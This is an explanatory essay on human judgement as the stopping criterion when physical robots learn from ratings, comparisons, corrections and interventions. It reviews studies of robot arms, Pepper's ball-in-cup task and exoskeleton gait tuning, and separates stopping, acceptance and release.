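# Human judgement as the stopping criterion when physical robots learn from feedback

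## Robots that learn from people, and the decision to stop teaching

An engineer can program a robot movement by movement, or a person can teach it by showing it the task, watching it try and responding to each attempt. The response may be a score, a choice between two attempts or a push on the arm, which software uses to change the robot's behaviour. Researchers have worked on this for several decades, and one aim throughout has been to let somebody who knows the job but not robotics teach it to a robot. In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues assume a teacher who has some expertise in the task, but not necessarily in machine learning or teaching.

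The robot learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing its actions from what it senses. For a robot arm, the input is usually a set of camera images plus the positions of the joints, and the output is the next short stretch of movement. The rule is normally a neural network. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) trained a network with 52 million adjustable numbers to put a cube in a tray, and other networks have billions. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the arm will do with an object it has never encountered. So the teacher finds out what the robot has learned by watching it, and at some point decides that it has learned enough. A *stopping criterion* is whatever determines when training ends, and here it is the teacher's judgement.

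Suppose a woman wants a robot arm, clamped to the end of her kitchen table, to move mugs from the table to a shelf. She guides the arm through the task a few times and then lets it try. It drops one mug and leaves another half over the edge of the shelf, and she corrects it after each mistake. By the end of the evening it has completed ten trials (full executions of the task) in a row without help, and she wants to stop. All ten used the same two empty mugs, in roughly the same place, with nobody else in the room. The arm could still fail more often than most people would tolerate, even though ten successes out of ten look like mastery.

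### The teaching loop

Some tasks need only a demonstration or a set of instructions. Others need a coach. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, compare the teaching of robots to the teaching of tennis, where no instructor could explain every possible stroke in advance and most of the learning comes from correcting the strokes that the pupil actually plays. With the mugs, the loop runs like this:

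1. The robot acts. The current policy drives the arm through a trial, or part of one.
2. The teacher compares what she saw with what she wanted.
3. She gives feedback, which is any signal about the robot's behaviour.
4. Software updates the policy, adjusting its numbers so that the behaviour she approved of becomes more likely and the behaviour she rejected less so.
5. Someone decides whether to go round again.

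Published methods describe the training steps in great detail but often cover the decision to stop in a phrase. The robotics company Physical Intelligence taught robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso by running the policy, labelling each trial a success or a failure, letting experts step in to fix mistakes, and retraining on the results. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) write in *π*0.6* that this process can be repeated "for several iterations as needed", but the method includes no test for whether another iteration is needed. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a person uses a 3D mouse to correct the arm, often at first and then less often, "until the policy converges".

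A teacher who judges a robot by its training session can overestimate how well it works alone. In *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed robot practised tasks such as inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder. An operator took over when necessary and confirmed at the end of each trial whether the robot had finished the job. The system kept only the confirmed successes and issued an updated policy after every five. For the screwdriver bit, it kept 41 trials, and the operator had control for under 4% of the recorded time. The record therefore shows only successes, with little help from the operator. The researchers then ran 20 trials without takeovers, because a takeover can rescue a trial that would otherwise fail. The policy completed 80% of the task's steps, which is a good result but weaker than the training record suggests.

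### What the teacher can tell the robot

Most teaching starts with demonstrations, in which the teacher performs the task through the robot, either by remote control or by moving its arm by hand. The woman does this when she takes the arm by the wrist and uses it to carry a mug to the shelf. The teacher then gives feedback, which can take several forms.

A *rating* judges what the robot has just done. The teacher presses a green button when the mug lands squarely and a red one when it wobbles. Ratings take little effort, but their meaning can change. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that whether people approve of an action depends on how the learner currently behaves, so green may mean "good" or "better than before".

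In a *comparison*, the teacher says which of two attempts she prefers. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık describes how users of a lower-body exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves the wearer's legs, helped tune its gait this way. Few people could demonstrate the ideal gait, but they can feel which of two is more comfortable. However, their preference doesn't show whether either gait is good. As Baraka and colleagues point out, a wearer will find it hard to choose between two bad gaits, and the one she chooses will still be bad.

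A person gives a *correction* to tell the robot what it should have done differently. The person may nudge the arm a little higher over the edge of the shelf or say a sentence. Bild (2026), in *Teaching Robots What Really Matters*, reports on a system that extends the complaint "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" to other electronics, such as phones and calculators.

In an *intervention*, the teacher takes control while the robot is acting to prevent or repair an error, for example by grabbing the arm as a mug tips. Both the timing of interventions and their absence carry information, but people are imperfect at the timing and the repair. The eight people who supervised a simulated robot for *Q-OIL* (2026) tended to step in once progress had stalled, and their action was better than the one the robot would have taken in only 52 to 70% of corrections. Software is also starting to do part of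 this work. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) cut human interventions by 57% by training a model to detect unproductive behaviour and recover from it.

### Why it matters that the robot is physical

A physical robot arm gathers practice far more slowly than a program that can play a million games of chess against itself overnight. Telrandhe and Sharma kept a ledger of every attempt by a small home-built arm that moved a cube from a table to a tray and back. In its first unattended session, a success took between 18 and 40 seconds, a failure could use up the full 48 seconds allowed, and ten minutes yielded 11 trials. At that rate a hundred trials take an hour and a half, with someone nearby to fetch the cube when the arm knocks it out of reach. Many learning algorithms need far more than that. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems*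 (2025) puts the usual requirement for learning by trial and error in the millions of interactions.

Practice also wears the robot out. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that its walking robot needed its screws tightened and sometimes its motors replaced, because a robot that is still exploring moves roughly and at random. *The Open Ant* (2026) treats tolerance of such wear, in motors, gearboxes and structure, as a design requirement for any robot meant to learn on its own hardware.

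Some trials cannot be undone. *Leave no Trace* (2017) contrasts a robot that pushes a block out of its reach, which someone can put back, with one that breaks a wine glass. Hitting a person who is standing in the wrong place would be worse, and researchers plan around that risk. In the user study that Bild describes, the 12 participants corrected simulated behaviour because this was safer, and the team tested the collected corrections separately, with demonstrations recorded on a real arm.

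These facts give the teacher reasons both to continue and to stop. People need more evidence before they trust a robot that can break things or hurt someone. But gathering that evidence takes more trials, and each trial takes time, adds wear and carries some of the risk that the teacher is trying to rule out. The woman who stops at ten therefore has reasons beyond laziness.

### Stopping, accepting, releasing

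When a person teaching a robot says "that'll do", they may be making three decisions at once. The first is to stop teaching, which depends on whether more feedback would improve the policy enough to justify the effort. The second is *acceptance*, the decision that the policy meets the requirements for its intended use. The third is *release*, permission for the robot to operate outside the teaching session, which depends on the robot, the room and the people in it as well as the policy.

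Deciding to stop teaching a robot is separate from deciding that it is good enough to use. If a gripper's pads are too smooth for glazed mugs, the arm may drop one in five however often its teacher corrects it. She should stop, because another fifty corrections wouldn't help, but she should not accept the robot as it is. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a system that also separated training from acceptance, retraining its policy from experience and then testing the new version before adopting it. On one task the new version failed several test trials, so the system kept the old one, which went on to succeed in 40% of held-out tests. On another task the system had held off retraining. When the researchers forced it to train and skipped the check, it succeeded in 20% of held-out tests, compared with 40% when it waited. With 20 held-out tests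 per task, that is four successes against eight, too few to measure the difference precisely, but finishing a round of training clearly did not guarantee a better robot.

When a person accepts a robot's policy as good enough, they accept it for a particular use. One of the policies that Telrandhe and Sharma trained succeeded in 10 of 10 trials when a person placed the cube by hand before each one. The same policy succeeded in 28 of 47 attempts in continuous running, where a second policy put the cube back and nobody tidied up between attempts. The first result would have justified accepting the policy for use with hand-placed cubes, but not for continuous running. More generally, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), reliability in use is fundamentally different from strong performance in training or in controlled tests.

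A person can also be right to accept a policy but wrong to release it. Suppose the woman writes down what she needs (empty mugs, this table, this shelf, an adult in the kitchen) and the policy passes a fair test of it. She is right to accept the policy, but the clamp has worked loose, nobody has set a limit on the arm's speed, and her two-year-old can reach the table. Leaving the arm running while she answers the door would be a mistake, for reasons that have nothing to do with the policy. *Physical AI* (2026) gives an industrial example, a fleet of vial-handling robots in which installing a good new policy alongside an old convention for interpreting its outputs can turn a useful learned correction into an unintended movement.

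The three decisions can also come in a different order. For example, a robot that keeps learning on the job starts work before its teaching ends.

Organisations that run many robots have reason to make these decisions separately. In the vial-handling example, the acceptance criteria are fixed beforehand. They cover contact loads, temperature, interventions and recovery time as well as completed work, because a policy that succeeds more often can still be worse in service if each failure takes longer to clear up. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes software that evaluates a policy in one step and writes a deployment ticket in another. The ticket gives a recommendation, the risks that stand in the way and an earlier policy to fall back on, and a human operator must then confirm the deployment. None of this is settled practice. Software companies routinely require a release to pass a hard pass-or-fail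 check, but *ROBOGATE* (2026) finds no established equivalent in robotics, and only limited guidance on validating learned policies in ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. The woman in the kitchen has no deployment ticket and makes all three decisions at once when she closes the teaching app.

### Formal criteria and satisfaction

A formal stopping criterion is a rule that a person or a computer can apply to the training record to get a definite answer. Two people who apply it to the same record should agree. The simplest is a success threshold, where training stops when the arm shelves at least 19 of 20 mugs without an intervention, with the mugs and positions taken from a list drawn up in advance.

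Another kind of rule ends teaching when the policy no longer changes. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of it as a baseline, stopping after a set number of consecutive demonstrations have left the policy unchanged. The weakness of this rule is that a teacher who keeps demonstrating with the same mug in the same place will soon meet the criterion, regardless of how the arm would handle a different mug.

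Their own proposal is a bound on *regret*, which is how much worse the robot's policy does than the best policy under the reward the teacher has in mind. A reward function is a numerical statement of how good each state or action is for the task. If $V$ is the total reward that a policy can expect to collect, they define

$$\text{regret} = \frac{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{robot}}}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

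so that 0 means as good as possible and 1 means no better than moving at random. If the best policy would score 10, random movement 2 and the robot 9, the regret is one eighth. Training stops when

$$P(\text{regret} \le \varepsilon \mid D) \ge \alpha$$

that is, when the demonstrations $D$ make it at least $\alpha$ probable (95%, say) that the regret is no larger than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The difficulty is that the reward is in the teacher's head, so the robot has to infer it from those same demonstrations.

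*Satisfaction* is the teacher's judgement that the behaviour seen so far is good enough. Much of its appeal is that it needs neither a list of objects, such as mugs, nor a reward function. But it depends on what the teacher has seen and how demanding she is. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) isolates the second factor with a simulated teacher who corrects the robot only when its error exceeds a fixed threshold, which represents how picky the teacher is. When the threshold was too high for the task, the corrections tailed off because the teacher was satisfied, even though the robot still made errors.

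The contrast is less clear than these definitions suggest, because the formal rules also rely on human judgement. People chose 19 out of 20 and $\varepsilon$, and deciding whether a given trial succeeded also depends on people. Amin and colleagues used human raters, while the 3D-mouse system used an image classifier trained on examples that people had supplied. But judging a single trial is a much narrower task than judging that the teaching is finished, and a teacher may judge trials very reliably yet be poor at deciding when to stop.

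A computed rule can also stop training too early. While Telrandhe and Sharma were training an early version of their cube policy, its error on demonstrations held back from training rose from 0.26 to 0.30. Over the same period, the arm went from approaching the cube without grasping it to completing the task unaided. If they had followed a standard machine-learning rule and stopped when the held-out error started to rise, the arm would have been unable to pick up the cube.

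## Why a person's satisfaction is used instead of a formal test

The woman in the kitchen could set a target of 19 mugs out of 20 and stop when the arm reaches it. Instead she stops when she is satisfied. People defend this with several arguments, some much stronger than others. They say that the goal is hard to put into a formula, that a home lacks the sensors to measure success, that part of the goal is taste, that the teacher is there anyway, and that a policy can stop changing before it performs well.

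### Writing the goal down

A person can follow the instruction "put the mug on the shelf", but to train a robot by trial and error, somebody has to turn it into a reward function, and the obvious choices go wrong. If the reward is the mug's height above the table, the arm can collect it by holding the mug in the air. If the reward is for contact between mug and shelf, the arm can slam the mug down. In *A User Study on Robot Skill Learning Without a Cost Function*, Vollmer and Hemion (2018) point out that even experts often struggle to write a cost function (a reward function with the sign reversed, so that lower is better) without causing unexpected behaviour, and they think it unrealistic to ask a home user to write one. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) reports that real robots still typically get their rewards from people who label each attempt by hand, or from hand-written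 functions that are brittle and take a lot of trial and error to tune.

The difficulty of writing a reward function explains why people supply the feedback, but not why the teaching should end when they feel satisfied. To guide learning well, a reward function usually has to rank bad attempts, while a stopping test only has to separate passes from failures. For a robot placing a mug on a shelf, anyone could write such a test: the mug must be upright and unbroken, with its whole base on the shelf.

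### Measuring success at home

Someone or something still has to check each mug. Vollmer and Hemion note that many cost functions depend on sensors outside the robot that people can set up in a laboratory but not at home. In 2018, that was a strong reason to rely on people's judgement.

The case for relying on a person's satisfaction is weaker now, because software can judge many attempts from ordinary video. Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models, which take in images and text together, on 2,831 attempts by real robots, and none did well across all the tasks. In October 2026, *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reported on a model that reads the instruction, looks at ten frames of the attempt and estimates the probability that the robot succeeded. On a type of robot arm it had trained on, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 95.2%. GPT-6 Astra,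 a general-purpose model, reached 93.3% on the same attempts from only four frames. Chen's model costs about 19 cents per thousand attempts to run, excluding video processing.

The model's balanced accuracy, however, fell to 78.2% in unfamiliar laboratories, and a kitchen is more like one of those. If the model correctly identifies 78% of successes and 78% of failures, and the arm shelves 95% of mugs, the model would classify about 75% of trials as successes. It would then count at least 19 successes in 20 trials only about one time in 40, so the woman would usually keep correcting an arm that already performed at the required level.

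Camera footage also doesn't always show whether a robot has succeeded. Chen had one person label 200 videos from public collections, and in 65 of them that person couldn't tell. Someone in the room with the robot can walk over and check the result directly.

### Pepper and the ball in the cup

Vollmer and Hemion tested whether ordinary people could take the place of the sensors. Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, held a cup with a ball hanging from it on a string, and had to swing the ball up and catch it. The researchers first guided its arm through one swing that was deliberately too hard, so that the ball flew over the cup. A standard search algorithm then produced ten slightly different versions of the swing, collected a score for each, shifted the average swing towards the best-scoring versions, and produced ten more. After eight batches, Pepper performed the final average swing,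 which brought the total to 82 attempts, including the opening swing.

In 15 sessions, the scores came from two cameras. Software found the video frame in which the falling ball passed the height of the cup, then measured the distance between ball and cup in the overhead view. In another 26 sessions, the scores came from members of the public aged 19 to 70, recruited around the campus, at daycare centres and in gyms. Each person taught one robot by rating every attempt from one to five stars on Pepper's tablet. Nobody told them how the robot learned or what the stars should measure, and the researchers did not change the algorithm to suit human ratings.

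The final swing caught the ball in 12 of the 15 camera sessions (80%) and in 16 of the 26 sessions with people (61.5%). Camera sessions averaged about 20 catches, with the first at around the 27th attempt, while sessions with people averaged about 18, with the first at around the 29th. Vollmer and Hemion found no statistically significant difference on any of their five measures, and concluded that the robot learned similarly well with untrained people.

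That conclusion is too strong for the final swing. The significance test gave p = 0.221, so if people and cameras were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 22% of the time. This is weak evidence of a difference, but not evidence that they are equally good. With so few sessions, the data fit anything from people doing roughly 9 percentage points better than the cameras to people doing 46 points worse. Even if the true rates were exactly 80% and 61.5%, an experiment of this size would miss the difference about four times in five. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 90 sessions on each side. To show that two methods are about equally good, researchers have to decide how large a gap they would ignore, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

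People had one advantage over the cameras. The cameras recorded 30 frames a second, and a ball falling at two metres a second moves almost seven centimetres between frames. When the ball bounced off the rim of the cup, the contact often fell between two frames. The software then measured the distance after the bounce, when the ball was already well to one side, and gave a very good swing a bad score. People could see and hear the ball hit the rim, and they tended to give those swings a high score. Vollmer and Hemion knew about the software's error and left it in because the camera sessions succeeded anyway, but they found that it caused more trouble with a smaller cup. The camera system was otherwise a demanding comparison, because the researchers had picked the cameras for their frame rate and written extra rules for awkward cases, such as the ball disappearing behind the robot's arm.

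How people used the stars seems to have mattered a great deal. Fifteen people said they had rated how close the ball came to the cup, and all 15 sessions succeeded. Four said they had compared each attempt with the one before, and in all four sessions the search converged too early. The algorithm ranked the ten swings in a batch by their stars. If a person gave a poor swing four stars because it followed a terrible one, and a good swing two stars because it followed a better one, the algorithm would rank the poor swing above the good one.

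The researchers fixed the number of attempts in advance and the tablet signalled the end, so none of the 26 participants decided when to stop. The experiment shows how well people can score a robot's attempts, but not whether they would have stopped teaching at the right moment. Participants were surprised when Pepper caught the ball and then went back to missing. Vollmer and Hemion suggest adding a button that ends the search at the first catch and keeps that swing. The teacher's satisfaction with a single success would then be the stopping criterion.

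### A policy that has stopped changing

In six of the 26 sessions, including the four with comparative ratings, the search converged too early, settling on a pattern of swings before Pepper had mastered the catch. The algorithm made this likely because it multiplied the variance of its random changes by 0.8 after each batch, regardless of where the ball landed. By the eighth batch, the variance had fallen to about a fifth of its starting value. A rule that ends training once the policy stops changing could easily have counted these sessions as successes, even though a person sitting in front of the robot could see that the ball was missing the cup.

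That is a good reason to distrust this rule, but a simple count of catches would have revealed the same failures. Relying on a person's satisfaction is easier to justify when no test better than convergence is available, which was mostly the case for a long time. Trinh and colleagues note that earlier research on learning from demonstration had not addressed how a robot could judge for itself whether its policy met a safety threshold, and that theoretical guarantees could require far more demonstrations than anyone would give.

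### The teacher is there anyway

A teacher already has to be in the room to fetch dropped mugs and stop the arm if something goes wrong, so asking whether she is satisfied takes almost no extra effort. Teaching the robot Pepper could take as little as 20 minutes, with no equipment beyond its own tablet.

A teacher's attention runs out, though. Pepper's teachers often complained that all the movements looked the same, and some gave every swing in a batch the same score, which gave the algorithm no basis for choosing its next change. The problem is worse when each judgement takes physical effort. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, gave their participants a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking so that tiredness wouldn't distort their choices.

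The woman's presence is an equally good reason to use a formal test. If she is already watching every trial, she can take a second to note each time the arm drops a mug. By the end of the evening, she has a success rate as well as an impression of how well the arm works.

### When comfort is the goal

Taste is the strongest reason to rely on a person's satisfaction, and the clearest examples come from exoskeletons. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) used Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 powered joints for people who have difficulty walking. Engineers had already computed a library of stable gaits for it, but they had no formula for which gait a given person would find comfortable. Energy use, a common measure in this field, could not indicate preference because Atalante's wearers don't need to put any effort into walking.

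The researchers' algorithm, CoSpar, asks the wearer to compare each walk with the one before. It assumes that each gait $x$ has a hidden value $f(x)$ to the wearer, and that the wearer perceives this value with some noise:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(A)-f(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise. If the two gaits are equally good, the wearer picks A half the time. If A is better by $2\sigma$, the wearer picks it about 92% of the time. CoSpar uses the answers to estimate the value of every gait in the library and the uncertainty of each estimate, assuming that similar gaits feel similar. To choose the next gait, it draws one plausible set of values at random and takes the best gait in that set. This favors gaits whose estimated value is high or uncertain, so the wearer tries few bad ones. The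 wearer can also ask for a longer or shorter step, which CoSpar records as a preference for the suggested gait.

Three able-bodied people each completed 20 trials with step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. They then tried three gaits without knowing which was which, and each ranked them in the order CoSpar had predicted.

*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to six features of the gait, including step width and pelvis tilt. Ten settings for each feature would make a million combinations, too many to estimate one by one while somebody waits in an exoskeleton. Its version of the method, LineCoSpar, therefore searches along one random line at a time, each passing through the best gait found so far. Six people completed 30 trials each. Then, without knowing that anything had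 changed, they compared their predicted favourite with four random gaits. Four people chose the predicted favourite every time, one chose it three times out of four, and one only once.

The researchers also looked for a formula that would account for everyone's choices. One fitted to five of the users correctly predicted only 12.5% of the sixth person's preferences, while a formula that rewarded a different kind of stability predicted all of that person's preferences. An engineer who had defined "comfort" using the first five people's choices would have given the sixth almost exactly the wrong gaits.

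Later studies used lighter devices that assist the hips, and found limits to what wearers can judge. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) had eight healthy people make 12 comparisons, each between two 20-second walks. Each person then chose between their favourite setting and an altered version. For four of the eight, the favourite failed this check when the alteration changed how quickly the push built up, perhaps because people hardly notice this once the peak comes at the right time. All eight also wanted the push that extends the hip to peak early in the stride, near the earliest time available. Some might have preferred a peak even earlier than the study let them try.

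Liu and colleagues had five people make 20 comparisons each. In the checks that followed, participants preferred their optimised setting to a random one 90.7% of the time, but were less consistent when the two settings were similar.

All these studies fixed the number of trials in advance. Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, let the wearer decide when to stop. Eleven people walked on a treadmill and used a thumbstick to adjust when a hip exoskeleton pushed and pulled. The session ended when they said they had found their preferred setting, which took 10.9 minutes on average. With that setting, they used 16.6% less energy than when they wore the exoskeleton without assistance, although nobody had asked them to save energy. Shifting any one of the timings by up to 8% of a stride made no significant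 difference to the saving. Unlike in the Pepper study, the researchers also tested for equivalence, and in all but two conditions they could rule out a change of more than 5%. But some people tried settings on only one side of where they started, so the setting that satisfied them may not have been the best one available.

### Defining success and estimating it

A wearer's word is enough to establish that a gait is comfortable, at least for that walk, but a mask that measures breathing could show that the wearer is wrong about whether the exoskeleton saves energy. *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?* reports that people on average notice a change in their energy use only when it reaches about 23%, while the exoskeletons of the past decade have typically saved about 10%. A wearer who judges comfort correctly may therefore have little idea whether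 the device is saving energy.

So satisfaction sometimes defines success and sometimes only estimates it. To tell which, ask what could prove the person wrong. If only a change of mind could do it, satisfaction defines success. If a measurement or an accident could do it while the person is still satisfied, then satisfaction is an estimate, and may be a poor one. The mug task contains both:

| Part of the task | Role of the woman's satisfaction | What could prove her wrong |
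|---|---|---|
| The handles point the way she likes | Defines success | Only a change of mind |
| The arm moves at a pace she finds pleasant | Defines success | Only a change of mind |
| The mug is upright on the shelf | Estimates it, very well | A closer look |
| The grip holds | Estimates it for the mugs she has tried | A wet or full mug |
| The force would not hurt a hand | Estimates it badly | A force gauge, or an injury |
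| The arm will work as well next week | Estimates it from tonight's trials | More trials |

Taste is a good reason to rely on the person's satisfaction in the first two rows. In the others, a measurement or a count would be better if she could get one. Her satisfaction is a substitute that is easy to get, but how well it works varies by row. It works very well for judging whether a mug is upright, because she can see the mug, and badly for judging force, which she can't see.

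Everyday words often cover both a person's preferences and facts about the robot. When she says that the arm should put the mugs down "gently", she may mean that she likes an unhurried movement with no clatter, and she is the authority on that. She may also mean that the arm won't crack a mug or crush a finger, but an arm can move slowly and quietly while squeezing far too hard. Similarly, with reliability, she can decide how many broken mugs a year she will put up with, but her decision doesn't determine how many the arm will break.

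The best objection to this distinction is that comfort is an estimate too. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) studied nine people with ankle or elbow exoskeletons and found that the settings a person liked tended to differ more as the walking speed or the load changed. A wearer who picks a favourite setting at a stroll is only guessing what will feel good at a brisk walk. Preferences may also shift over time, as Tucker and colleagues acknowledge in the LineCoSpar paper. The woman wants an arm she can live with all year, and a pace she likes tonight may irritate her by March. On this view, satisfaction never defines success and is always a prediction, either about the mugs or about how she will feel later.

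Much of this is right, and it means that people should judge even a matter of taste more than once, under different conditions. Still, if she is wrong about the pace, she will find out when it annoys her, and nobody else can find out for her. But she may never notice a mistake about the force. She could be happy with the arm for a year even though it was strong enough to break her two-year-old's fingers.

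## How teaching ends with ratings, comparisons, corrections and interventions

Celemin and colleagues list the open-endedness of the learning process among the challenges of having a human teacher in the loop. A demonstration of putting a mug on a shelf ends when the mug is there, but no such event marks the last rating or correction, so teaching has to end in some other way. A teacher who gives ratings can switch the learning off. When a teacher answers the robot's questions, the robot may stop asking them. A teacher who corrects mistakes, or takes over to prevent them, does so less and less often. These endings differ in how much they reveal about whether the robot can do the task.

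### A button that switches learning off

In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) taught a wheeled robot called Nexi to move in response to an object the trainer could carry around the room. Every couple of seconds, Nexi chose to turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still, based on the object's distance and direction. The trainer held a remote control made for slide presentations. One button gave a rating of +1 and another gave −1. A third turned learning on and off, and a fourth turned learning off and stopped the robot to prevent collisions.

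The method, called TAMER, learns to predict the trainer's ratings:

1. Nexi takes an action $a$ in a situation $s$, and the trainer presses a button.
2. People react late, so the software credits the rating to whatever Nexi was doing between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier.
3. To estimate how the trainer would rate an action now, the software averages the ratings of that action in the most similar past situations. With 30 rated left turns, it uses the five most similar. It shrinks the ratings from less similar situations towards zero.
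4. Nexi takes the action with the highest predicted rating, $\arg\max_a \hat{R}_H(s,a)$.

TAMER assumes that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when rating it, so the robot Nexi doesn't plan ahead and only has to choose what the trainer would approve of now.

Unlike Pepper, Nexi didn't try random variations, so the trainer always saw what it had learned so far. This made it easier to judge when to stop. The trainer could also switch learning off, watch the robot act on what it had learned, and switch learning back on if something was wrong.

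The trainer taught five behaviours, including approaching the object, stopping about two feet from it, and turning away from it. In a "toy tantrum", Nexi turned from side to side unless the object was close in front of it. Knox and colleagues report that active training took between 4.7 minutes for the tantrum and 27.3 minutes for the approach. The five sessions lasted 81 minutes in total, and learning was off for about 26 of those minutes. Learning was off for more than half of the session in which the trainer taught Nexi to move as if the object were a magnet repelling it.

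Knox alone gave the ratings for all five behaviours. The chapter reports training times and maps of the predicted ratings, but no success rate. Omitting a success rate is reasonable for a toy tantrum, because the trainer's own idea of the behaviour is the only standard. But the results show only that someone who knows the algorithm well can train a robot to his own satisfaction within half an hour. Knox and colleagues say further work with many trainers is needed to establish how general their findings are.

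Even an expert trainer could misunderstand what the robot was responding to. Nexi located the object through cameras in the room, and when Knox carried it out of their range, the robot kept acting on its last known position. His ratings were then based on a position the robot couldn't detect. This was the most common cause of failed sessions. After the researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object, he taught the remaining four behaviours in consecutive sessions. The same misunderstanding could also lead a trainer to stop too early, because a robot that stands still after losing track of the object looks like one that has learned to stand still.

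A rule can end the teaching instead of a button. *Interactive Robot Task Learning* (Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues, 2022) again used Pepper and the ball-in-cup task, with 30 people teaching either by giving stars or by choosing the better of two swings. Teaching ended after five catches in a row or 80 swings, whichever came first. Eight of the people who gave stars and three of those who compared swings never got five in a row, although the researchers judged that only one robot in each group had failed to learn. The rule can also be too lenient, because a robot that catches the ball half the time has about a 73% chance of catching five in a row at some point in 80 swings.

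Robots that learned from comparisons first caught the ball after 19 swings on average, against 36 for those that learned from star ratings. Comparisons lost this advantage when the feedback came from cameras instead of people, so the difference seems to come from how people judge. Ten of the people who gave stars said they had become stricter. At first they gave high ratings when the ball came close to the cup, but after the first catch they gave them only for catches. A teacher who plans to stop "when it's getting five stars every time" may therefore be applying a different standard by the end of the session.

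### When another question isn't worth asking

With comparisons, the robot can decide when to stop. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, derived a rule for this. They assume that a person's reward function is a weighted sum of known features of a movement, such as its speed and its distance from obstacles. The robot doesn't know the weights, $\omega$, so it keeps a probability for each possible set of them. Teaching then goes as follows:

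1. The robot shows two movements, and the person picks one.
2. The software raises the probability of weights that would have made this choice likely, and lowers the others.
3. It searches for the question $Q$ with the highest value, where $q$ is the person's answer:

$$\text{value}(Q) = I(\omega; q \mid Q) - c(Q)$$

4. If even the best question has a negative value, the robot stops. Otherwise it asks that question.

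Here $I$ is the information that the answer is expected to give about the weights, measured in bits, and $c$ is the cost of the question to the person. The information can be split into two parts:

$$I(\omega; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\right]$$

The first part is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer, and the second is the person's own uncertainty when choosing. Each is 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. Suppose the kitchen arm moves one mug quickly and another slowly. If the robot can't predict which the woman prefers, but she knows, her answer is worth about 1 bit. If the two speeds are almost the same, the robot still can't predict her answer, but she is guessing too, so the answer is worth almost nothing. Later, when the robot can predict her answer to any question with at least 95%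 confidence, no answer can be worth more than 0.29 bits. If the effort of answering is counted as 0.3 bits, the robot then stops asking.

To decide whether to stop, the robot needs to consider only the next question. Different answers reveal some of the same information, so on average a question is no more useful after others have been answered than before. If the best question isn't worth asking now, no series of questions will be.

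The cost is hard to set because nobody knows how many bits ten seconds of the woman's time are worth. Bıyık and colleagues used a cost that favoured questions about movements differing mainly in one feature, which may be easier to interpret. To set its overall level, they simulated 100 users, found the level at which the robot would stop just as its estimate of each user's weights stopped improving, and took the average. On 100 new simulated users, the rule came close to the best possible balance of information and cost. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, a later paper from 2020, reports a similar result, also with simulated users. But the researchers could tell when the estimate stopped improving only because they had invented the users and knew their true weights, which no one can look up for a real person.

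The study with real people didn't test the stopping rule, because the researchers fixed the number of questions in advance. Fifteen people took part in simulations and 12 used a real robot, and each answered 30 questions.

Even with the right cost, the rule only determines when the robot has learned enough about what the person wants. The arm could be certain that the woman likes her mugs moved slowly, with the handles to the left, and still drop one in five. The robot may also stop asking without learning that she hates the motor's noise, if noise isn't one of the features.

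### Silence as approval

A teacher who gives corrections doesn't need a button or a rule to end the teaching. She nudges the robot arm when it does something wrong and leaves it alone when it does well, so the teaching gradually ends as the nudges become rarer. But she might stop nudging for reasons unrelated to the arm's performance.

Bıyık describes a model, MILE, of when a person will step in. Simplified to one possible action by the person and one by the robot, it is:

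$$P(\text{step in}) = \Phi\big(Q(a_{\text{person}}) - Q(a_{\text{robot}}) - c\big)$$

$Q$ is how well the task can be expected to go after an action, $c$ is the effort of stepping in, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in the exoskeleton studies. The robot's action here is the one the person expects, which may not be the one it takes. If the woman's action would be better by 3 and the effort is 1, she will step in about 98% of the time. If her action would be better by only 0.5, she will step in about 31% of the time. If she is tired and the effort rises to 4, she will correct even the larger mistake only about 16% of the time, although the arm hasn't improved.

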